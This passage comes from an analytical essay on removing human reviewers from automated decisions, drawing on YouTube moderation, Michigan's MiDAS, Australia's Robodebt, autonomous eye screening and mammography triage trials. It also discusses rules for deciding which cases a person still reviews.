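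The true share of wrong removals in the second quarter was probably between 1.4 percent and 50 percent, which is too wide a range to be much use. The 1.4 percent figure includes only mistakes that somebody appealed, and about 97 percent of removals led to no appeal. The 50 percent figure covers only people who thought their case was strong enough to appeal.

It's also unclear how much of the increase came from the missing reviewers. YouTube lowered its threshold for removal, rather than raising it to make up for the missing review, because it considered leaving a harmful video online worse than taking down a harmless one. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from the lower threshold, and YouTube would have made them even with a very accurate system.

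YouTube also limited the damage each mistake could do. A removal normally brings a strike, and a creator who gets repeated strikes can lose the channel. During this period YouTube withheld strikes for videos that nobody had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. A creator whose harmless video was removed might lose views and income until someone restored it, but would usually keep the channel.

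In September 2020, YouTube began bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people and that the company had chosen to err on the side of protecting users. He said trained reviewers were especially important for nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. According to an undated YouTube help page, in most cases the software only flags content, and a person evaluates it before YouTube acts.

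### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Errors were much more serious in Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS made most of these decisions without human review.

The state has not published exactly how MiDAS worked, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the main steps, based on court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched employers' and claimants' records for signs of fraud, then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which many people had no reason to check, and allowed 10 days for a reply. Next, a letter informed the person of the fraud charge. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money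 from the person's wages and tax refunds. The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus a 400 percent penalty.

Northern Express describes the case of a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while she received benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The system treated the mismatch as fraud. Both sets of figures would have added up to the same amount over any two-week pay period, which a person comparing them might well have noticed. It took Martin a year and a half to win her case.

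The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it after the state had re-examined some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 cases by then and found no fraud in 20,965.

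*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the state's later review of the rest. The agency reversed 85 percent, or about 34,000, of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. The 85 percent figure is a better estimate than 93 percent because it covers all the fully automated findings that people had not appealed. The agency also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 findings, which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

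This is the closest any of these cases comes to comparing the same system with and without people. It wasn't an experiment, so the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the others from the start. Investigators may also have cleared some people before any fraud finding, and the count would not include them. Still, the gap is large, and it's plausible that involving staff prevented many false accusations.

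But a 44 percent reversal rate is a very poor result for human review. An earlier release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain it. When the agency had reviewed about half of the cases in which staff were involved, 72 percent of the reversals were due to the practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

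Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefits. Averaged over the quarter, the earnings come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits. An investigator who accepts the average as evidence will confirm the finding. To discover the mistake, the investigator has to ask the employer for the weekly figures. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

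In most of the cases that the agency reversed, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. It reversed others because it could no longer prove its case after the employer didn't supply a weekly breakdown. The system was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 85 percent figure suggests. But a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of intent, and someone who had mistakenly received $1,000 would owe $5,000 if the state called it fraud.

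Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also had trouble importing records, so the state often accused people without all the information it needed.

The errors came to light through appeals, lawsuits and pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan. The state's accounts had already contained a warning sign. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The sudden rise could have meant that the state had become much better at catching fraud, but someone should at least have checked a sample of cases. Instead, the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

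Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff now investigate and decide every fraud case, and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The agency made these practices part of a court settlement in 2017 and set out to refund more than $20.8 million. Some of the people affected waited nearly nine years for a class action to end in a further $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024).

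### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same averaging mistake over whole years instead of quarters. It paid income support based on what a person earned each fortnight, and it checked the earnings people reported against tax office records. But employers had to give the tax office only an annual total. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department could divide this total evenly across the year and demand repayment for any fortnight in which the average was higher than the person's reported earnings.

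The comparison with tax records predated the automated system. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report he wrote as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the earlier process. The department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Its officers investigated the 20,000 or so that carried the highest risk, and the department did nothing about the rest. In each investigation, officers asked the person for an explanation and could use legal powers to obtain records from employers.

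Under the new system, the department sent letters automatically and stopped using its powers to get records from employers. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held in 2010. If they didn't reply, or couldn't account for every fortnight, the system filled the gaps with the average. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as before.

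Under Robodebt, a discrepancy that nobody examined could become a debt, whereas previously it had cost the recipient nothing. The system could also add a 10 percent recovery fee unless the person gave a reasonable excuse.

One complainant, whom Glenn calls Ms C, received a debt of A$4,386.09 after the system averaged her income. She found it hard to get payslips because one employer had closed and another had archived its records. While she was still disputing the debt, a collection agency demanded immediate payment. She told the government that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. When an officer finally reassessed the case by hand, the debt fell to A$507.55.

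It's harder to say how the error rate changed. Glenn noted that about 20 percent of the people contacted owed nothing, much the same as under the manual process. He objected to calling this an error rate, and his objection was reasonable because these people had cleared up the discrepancy before it became a debt. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, gives a similar figure of 25.5 percent for manual checks in 2009–10.

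But the 20 percent leaves out people who ended up with a false debt because they never replied or couldn't find their payslips. The department had also extended its checks from the riskiest discrepancies to many less suspicious ones, a larger share of which were probably innocent. If the share of people who cleared their names stayed the same, more innocent people were probably failing to do so, and the number of false debts could have been growing.

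The department's trial of the new approach could also have given false reassurance, because staff could fix problems that would remain without them. From July 2015, officers applied the approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Everyone who responded in that period spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation, use some judgement and enter the information correctly. Glenn believes the project team failed to recognise how important this was.

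Complaints and press coverage exposed the problem by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. In April 2017, the Ombudsman's office concluded that the system was consistent with the law, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. It also found that another official had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for Cabinet, and it cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. An outside watchdog can partly make up for the loss of internal checks, but only if the organisation gives it accurate information.

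The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process did not comply with social security law. It later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government has also had to pay compensation, and iTnews reported in September 2025 that the government had offered another A$475 million.

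The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations, including publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. The inquiry called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The inquiry was right, and the most valuable work the department removed was finding out what people had earned in each fortnight. An officer who only approved averaged earnings would have produced the same unlawful debts.

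### Do lessons from rule-based systems still apply?

The Royal Commission described Robodebt as a rigid set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt did not use machine learning. MiDAS seems to have worked similarly, although its exact design isn't public. A reasonable objection is that such systems are a poor guide to modern AI, which can take far more information into account.

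The objection is right about error rates. We can't infer how often a machine learning model would be wrong at the same task from the fact that 85 percent of MiDAS's unreviewed findings were found to be wrong. Rule-based systems and machine learning models also fail differently. A bad rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, so an expert who reads the rule can often predict the mistake, and changing the rule fixes it everywhere. A machine learning model's errors are usually harder to predict from its design, so finding them depends more on testing and checking real cases. If anything, this makes human review more useful for machine learning.

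The lesson about evidence applies to both. No system, however sophisticated, can work out from an annual total what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A modern language model might read payslips accurately and save officers a lot of time, but someone still has to obtain the payslips. Better software also doesn't justify treating a person's silence as proof, because they may never have seen the letter.

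### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the damage can lead to blindness. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, systematic screening prevents 95 percent of vision loss. But there are too few eye specialists, doctors don't always refer their patients, and many patients who are referred don't go.

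In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system reports whether they show signs of more than mild disease. No eye specialist looks at the images before the patient gets the result.

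The FDA based its decision on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, for which Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 primary care patients who had diabetes but no history of diabetic eye disease. The researchers compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed photographs and scans. The system correctly identified 87.2 percent of the people who had more than mild disease (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2 percent) and 90.7 percent of those who did not. It obtained usable images for 96.1 percent of participants, so a few people would still need another kind of examination.

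In the trial, 23.8 percent of participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 patients with the same rate of disease, the system would find about 208 of the 238 who had it and miss 30. It would also wrongly flag about 71 of the others. A system that stopped benefits or accused people of fraud with this accuracy would do a lot of harm.

Removing the reviewer was workable here largely because a positive result leads to an appointment with a specialist, who examines the patient before deciding on any treatment. The 71 healthy people would therefore have an anxious wait and lose some time and perhaps some money. In effect, the system removes the specialist only from the cases it classifies as negative.

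The 30 people with missed disease are the greater worry, because no specialist would look at their images. Repeat screening gives the system another chance to find the disease. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that leading medical societies recommend an annual eye examination for people with diabetes. If each test had an independent 12.8 percent chance of missing the disease, two tests in a row would miss it 1.6 percent of the time. The real figure is likely to be higher, because whatever made the disease hard to see the first time may still be there a year later, although disease that has progressed may be easier to detect. Repeat screening works only if patients come back, so a clinic that gives a reassuring result has to make sure patients know they need to return.

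The task is also unusually narrow. The system looks for one disease in one type of image, and specialists agree on a detailed scale for grading it. That made it possible to test the system against a clear standard before anyone relied on it. Testing MiDAS in the same way would have required first deciding how to establish that a person intended to commit fraud.

Many patients would otherwise not have been examined at all. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites the ACCESS randomised trial, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. Every case the system finds is a gain when it examines people who would otherwise go unscreened, but if it replaces specialists who were already examining everyone, the clinic has to compare the cases it misses with those the specialists would have missed.

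The system has spread since the trial, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. A competing product, EyeArt, found 95.7 percent of the cases that needed referral in a study of 30,405 screening visits in England. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) describes three studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. The maker of AEYE-DS employs several of the paper's authors, including Dvey-Aharon. The number of clinics shows that the product is popular, and the ACCESS result shows that more people get tested, but neither measures how many patients with missed disease later lose some of their sight. That figure matters most for deciding whether removing the reviewer is safe.

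When clinicians read every image, their corrections steadily reveal the system's mistakes. Without those corrections, the clinic still learns about wrong flags from specialists but hears much less about missed cases, a loss that accuracy figures don't capture. The manufacturer has a reason to care about both kinds of error because, unusually, it has accepted contractual liability for the system's results. Michigan and Australia, by contrast, collected money from their wrong findings until courts and public pressure made them give it back.

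### Comparing the four removals

| | YouTube | MiDAS | Robodebt | Eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of system** | Machine learning | Apparently fixed rules | Fixed rules | Machine learning |
| **Check removed** | Review before a video came down | Staff decision on whether there was fraud | Officers' inquiries into fortnightly income | Specialist's reading of the images |
| **Errors with people involved** | 25% of appeals succeeded | 44% of findings reversed | 20–25% of discrepancies cleared; wrong debts unknown | Depends on the specialist; often no examination |
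| **Errors without them** | 50% of appeals succeeded | 85% of findings reversed | About 20% cleared; wrong debts unknown | 13% of disease missed, 9% of healthy people flagged |
| **Effect of one error** | Lost video, usually no strike | Fraud finding, repayment and 400% penalty | False or inflated debt | Needless appointment, or disease missed until a later test |
| **How errors surfaced** | Appeals | Appeals, lawsuits and a state review | Complaints, press coverage and legal action | Trial before use |
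| **What changed afterwards** | Reviewers returned from September 2020 | Staff decided all fraud cases from August 2015 | No debts from averages alone after November 2019 | Specialists still examine people with positive results |

The percentages in different columns measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which system is more accurate. The consequences are easier to compare. YouTube made far more mistakes than Michigan, but it could restore a video and usually withheld further penalties. The eye test sends people with positive results to someone who can find the mistake. Michigan and Australia demanded money based on a discrepancy, and the person affected had to prove there was an innocent explanation.

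Four cases can't show how often removing reviewers goes wrong. Failures that lead to lawsuits or public inquiries leave thousands of pages of evidence, while an office that stops checking its incoming mail and has no trouble is unlikely to publish anything about it. Well-known cases therefore probably make removal look more dangerous than it usually is. But some failures also stay hidden, especially where the people affected pay without complaining or never learn that a system passed them over.

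The organisations also changed several things at once. YouTube set its filters to catch more content, Michigan introduced a new computer system with faulty data, and Australia multiplied the number of cases and stopped contacting employers. Nobody can say exactly how much of the harm would have been prevented by having a person check each output alone. To find out, an organisation would have to review a random sample of cases and compare them with the rest before dismissing its reviewers.

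Meta is now replacing human moderators. If the company released the accuracy audits its Oversight Board has asked for, they could provide better evidence than any of these histories.

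## Choosing which cases a person must still see

An organisation that can't have people check every case can still send some to a person and let the system handle the rest alone, an approach researchers call deferral. It needs a routing rule, which is a stated way of choosing the cases that people see. A good rule can keep most of the benefit of human review at a small part of the cost, but whoever writes it has to know roughly where the system makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

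### Four routing rules

The simplest rule is to review everything. This suits a new system with unknown weaknesses, because nobody has to predict where the errors are and reviewers' corrections gradually reveal the weaknesses. It also makes sense when many outputs are wrong and each error is costly, as with the 18,900 flagged claims in the earlier example. But reviewers may spend most of their time on correct outputs, and may have to rush if there are too few reviewers.

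Reviewing by consequence means that a person sees every case in which a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, however confident the system is. A benefits agency might let software send letters asking for documents but require an official to approve every decision to stop a payment. The rule is easy to explain and audit, and it still applies when the system is confident but wrong. But it can fill reviewers' days with cases that the system almost always gets right.

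Reviewing by uncertainty sends people the cases that the system is least sure about. Many systems already produce a confidence score, so this is easy to set up. If the score is reasonably accurate, reviewers find more errors per hour than they would in a random selection. A rule of this kind had the lowest cost in the river-temperature test described earlier. The weakness of reviewing by uncertainty is that it puts a very doubtful €100 decision ahead of a slightly doubtful €10,000 one.

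To review by expected loss, the organisation multiplies the chance of an error in each case by the harm it would do, and reviewers start with the cases that have the highest result. A case with a 2 percent chance of a €10,000 error has an expected loss of €200. Reviewers see it before a case with a 30 percent chance of a €100 error, which has an expected loss of €30, even though the second case is 15 times as likely to be wrong. A bad estimate of either the chance or the harm can put a case in the wrong place.

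### 500 reviews for 10,000 cases

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and has enough staff to review 500. The figures below are invented.

| Type of decision | Cases per day | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large back payment | 400 | 2% | €10,000 | €200 |
| Ending a benefit | 300 | 0.1% | €50,000 | €50 |
| Small adjustment | 600 | 30% | €100 | €30 |
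| Routine renewal | 8,700 | 1% | €100 | €1 |

Without review, errors cost €121,700 a day. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80 percent of errors of every type and never overturn a correct decision. The same 500 reviews then produce very different results depending on the rule the agency uses to choose cases.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors caught per day | Loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
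| Uncertainty | 500 small adjustments | 120 | €12,000 |
| Consequence | 300 benefit endings, 200 large payments | 3.4 | €44,000 |
| Expected loss | 400 large payments, 100 benefit endings | 6.5 | €68,000 |
| Everything, with 20 times the staff | All 10,000 | 220 | €97,360 |

Routing cases by expected loss achieves about 70 percent of the benefit of a full review with 5 percent of the work. Routing by uncertainty catches far more errors but is the worst of the three affordable rules, and a manager who judged reviewers by the number of corrections would choose it.

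The agency could try to review every case with its existing staff, but each review would then last 15 seconds instead of five minutes. Reviewers would have to catch 56 percent of errors in that time to prevent as much loss as the expected-loss rule does.

The example also shows how many reviewers the agency should employ. The next 200 reviews would go to the remaining decisions to end benefits, and each would prevent €40 of loss. By the break-even rule, the agency should hire more reviewers if a review costs less than €40.

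The least reliable number in the table is the 0.1 percent chance of wrongly ending a benefit. It takes thousands of error-free test cases to establish a rate that low, and few agencies will have tested that many. If the true rate were above 0.4 percent, a benefit ending would have a higher expected loss than a large payment, and the consequence rule would be the best of the three. The agency could therefore review all 300 benefit endings and use expected loss to allocate the other 200 reviews. If the table's figures are right, this precaution would cost €24,000 a day in errors that reviewers would otherwise have prevented. That is expensive, but it may be worthwhile when the harm is irreversible and the error rate is uncertain.

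Choosing cases by expected loss can also be hard on people with small claims. Nobody reviews the 600 small adjustments made every day, and 180 of them are wrong. The agency should check that €100 is the right figure for someone with no savings. It should also give these people a quick way to get mistakes corrected, and a 30 percent error rate is a good reason to fix the software.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

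The mathematics of deferral goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters. A machine that can't read a character may do better to reject it, leaving it for a person, than to guess. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses the balance between the two. In the earlier notation, with p now the chance of an error in one particular case, the machine should reject that case when

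p > k/L

For example, if an error costs €100 and a rejection costs €5, the machine should reject every case with more than a 5 percent chance of error. This is the break-even rule from earlier, applied to one case at a time and assuming the reviewer never makes mistakes.

The last condition is a serious limitation, because the cases that confuse a machine may confuse people too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the system with the person's decisions taken into account, a method called learning to defer. During training, the system either decides a case or passes it on. The training process then tries to reduce

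system's losses on the cases it keeps + person's losses on the cases it passes on

Deferring a case to a person who would get it wrong brings no benefit. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a system to choose which cases to defer by treating "defer" as an extra answer. If all errors are equally bad and review takes no resources, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the system to be right about that case.

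Suppose a tool has a 40 percent chance of misreading a blurred scan, and a radiologist has a 45 percent chance. For a clear scan from another patient, the tool's chance is 10 percent, but the radiologist's is 2 percent because she knows about the patient's earlier surgery. Chow's rule would send her the blurred scan first, because the tool is more likely to misread it. Learning to defer would send her the clear one, because she is less likely than the tool to misread it. The blurred scan needs a better image, whoever reads it. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had an advantage similar to the radiologist's when they could look up family histories that were missing from the score.

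An organisation can improve the expected-loss rule in the same way, by ranking cases by p × c × L instead of p × L, where c is the catch rate for that type of case, and subtracting the harm from correct outputs that reviewers overturn. If reviewers caught only 10 percent of the errors in large back payments, perhaps because the file lacks the necessary evidence, each of those reviews would prevent €20 of loss instead of €160, and reviewing benefit endings would do more good.

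However, learning to defer needs a lot of data. The organisation must record its reviewers' decisions in many cases and establish which were right. The results may not apply to new staff or to a busier office. They may also be misleading if the reviewers worked alone when the organisation collected the data but will see the system's answer in future, because a wrong answer can influence them. Most organisations can probably manage only a simpler version, with a separate catch rate for each broad type of case.

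### Equal accuracy, unequal review

A system's overall accuracy doesn't determine how much review it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system looked through the records, gave an answer, and stated its confidence as a percentage. A clinician would review answers below a confidence threshold, and the rest would be accepted without review.

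The researchers, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, calculated the reliability of the whole arrangement as

R = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The researchers set a separate threshold for each system using half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76 percent of the time, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

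In the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 working alone was right 72.8 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. But GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its answers to pass, compared with 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5, which would mean 960 more reviews a day in an organisation with 10,000 daily cases. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84 percent of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78 percent for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

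The size of the gap depended partly on which thresholds were available. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence levels, and it met the researchers' requirement only when every case was reviewed. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet Qwen required review of 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax 33.9 percent, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold produced far more reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

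No clinicians took part in the test. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, so they also calculated how low that figure could go before each system failed. The limit was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4, so only Sonnet 5 would pass if reviewers were right 75 percent of the time. The assumption also meant that no arrangement could be more than 90 percent reliable, however many answers people checked.

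A target of 76 percent is low for medical work. Reviewing the least confident answers still left about 43 wrong answers among the 264 from Sonnet 5 that skipped review. A hospital would probably want a much higher target, but with these systems even a target of 85 percent meant reviewing more than 90 percent of cases.

### Testing a confidence score

A confidence score can be useful in two ways. It can rank cases well, so that wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than right ones. It can also be well calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the outputs with a 90 percent score are right.

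If an organisation sends the least confident 5 percent of cases to a person, the system only has to rank cases well by confidence. Its confidence scores must also be calibrated if the organisation multiplies the chance of an error by the harm. Suppose a system gives large back payments an average confidence of 98 percent, but only 90 percent of those decisions are right. If each error loses €10,000, the expected loss is €1,000 a case instead of €200. If the system were equally overconfident about every type of case, the order might hardly change, but the organisation would still employ too few reviewers.

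Calibration can differ between places because patients, forms, equipment and record-keeping differ. In *Validación y calibración de un sistema de inteligencia artificial para el cribado*, an abstract on breast screening in the Basque Country, Muñoz de la Parte, López Mintegi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI for this purpose needs rigorous validation adapted to the local context. For a basic test of calibration, the organisation takes a random sample of its own cases, establishes the right answers independently, groups the cases into bands by confidence score, and compares the scores in each band with the share of cases the AI got right.

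The test needs more cases than people might expect. If 95 of 100 outputs in a band are right, the Wilson interval for accuracy runs from about 89 to 98 percent. The chance of an error could therefore be from about 2 to 11 percent, and the expected loss is just as uncertain.

A confidence score can also be accurate on average but badly wrong for a particular group. Suppose a system makes errors in 2 percent of 9,000 ordinary claims and 22 percent of 1,000 claims from people who work abroad, for an overall error rate of 4 percent. A score that gave every claim 96 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it could not identify the people most likely to suffer a mistake. The organisation should therefore repeat the test for each group that might differ, especially where the system's data is known to be poor.

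### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on routing in practice comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas, which they viewed after first reading the images without the marks. Radiologists were instructed to call back women in the riskiest 1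 percent for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

A score of 10 meant that a mammogram was among the riskiest tenth, because the makers had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would receive each score. In earlier studies, this group contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening detects. At the trial's detection rate, a mammogram with a score of 10 therefore had only a 5 or 6 percent chance of a detected cancer. The routing rule needed only a ranking by risk, which the score provided.

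The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The figures on detection and workload are from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Those on interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

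| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily better. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

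The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the AI-supported method narrowly met this standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12 percent reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, although the researchers treat these comparisons as only descriptive.

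Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small and invasive, but some may have been treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the benefit from the overtreatment.

All the readings were done at one Swedish centre, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. The trial also tested the routing and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Other programmes have had similar results. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI-supported reading in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while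 radiologists' workload fell by a third.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women. But every mammogram still had a human reader, so the trial didn't test AI reading alone.

### Clearing scans with no reader

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, addressed that question more directly. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto reports them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial included 31,301 women and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Under the new method, mammograms that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

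This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, presumably because the AI helped the radiologists with the mammograms they did read. The share of women called back also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, which means about seven more women were called back for each additional cancer found. The increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same.

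However, people apparently still read the mammograms that the AI cleared. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah lists double reading of all cases both with and without the software. This was a good way to protect the women and find cancers that the AI had cleared. But it means the trial estimated what would happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms, rather than observing it. Detection rates also can't show how many women with cleared mammograms would develop an interval cancer.

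The share of cleared mammograms that are normal is a poor measure of safety. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so even a tool that cleared all of them would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Suppose 63 of 10,000 women have a detectable cancer, and a tool clears 6,360 of the 10,000 mammograms. If 3 percent of the cancers are among those cleared, 99.97 percent of the cleared mammograms are normal. If 10 percent are, the figure is still 99.9 percent, although the tool has missed more than three times as many cancers.

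A programme shouldn't reject AI clearance just because it misses some cancers, since two radiologists miss some too. In MASAI's comparison group, the two radiologists found only about 74 percent of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years. The evidence justifies a larger trial in which nobody reads the low-risk mammograms and researchers follow the women for at least two years, but it doesn't yet show that clearance is as safe as having one radiologist read each mammogram.

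An organisation estimating workload should count all the human work that a routing rule creates, including disputes and escalations. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière reviewed different ways of using AI and concluded that routing consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. But using AI in place of the second reader may simply create more disagreements for other radiologists to settle.

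### How routing rules fail

The most dangerous errors under an uncertainty rule are those the system makes with high confidence, because no person sees them. Raising the threshold doesn't always help. Some of the Gemini systems in the hospital-records test assigned 100 percent confidence to as many as 73 percent of their answers, and no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones within that group. An organisation can reduce the danger by adding triggers for human review that don't depend on the system's confidence, such as a missing document, a conflict between two databases or an old record. At Minab, a rule that sent every target with an outdated record to an analyst would have applied no matter how confident people were that the school was a military site. Random audits of cleared cases can find confident errors that the triggers miss.

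A rule can also stop working when the cases change. HMRC's travel data, for example, was much less reliable for families in Northern Ireland, so any confidence score based on the general population would have been too high for them. A software update can have a similar effect by changing what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography AI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, the share was about 45 percent in both versions, so an improvement on one kind of case doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The organisation should therefore test its threshold again after every update.

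Managers may also adjust a threshold to match the number of staff on duty. In the benefits example, suppose illness reduces capacity from 500 reviews a day to 300. If the agency raises the threshold so that the queue still clears by the end of the day, it will drop 100 large payments and 100 benefit endings from review, and the loss prevented will fall by €20,000 a day. Nothing will look wrong, because the queue will still be empty each evening. To stop this from going unnoticed, the agency could set the threshold according to risk, require a named person to approve any change, and report cases above the threshold that nobody reviewed. It could also hold those cases until someone is available, if the delay would do less harm than an error.

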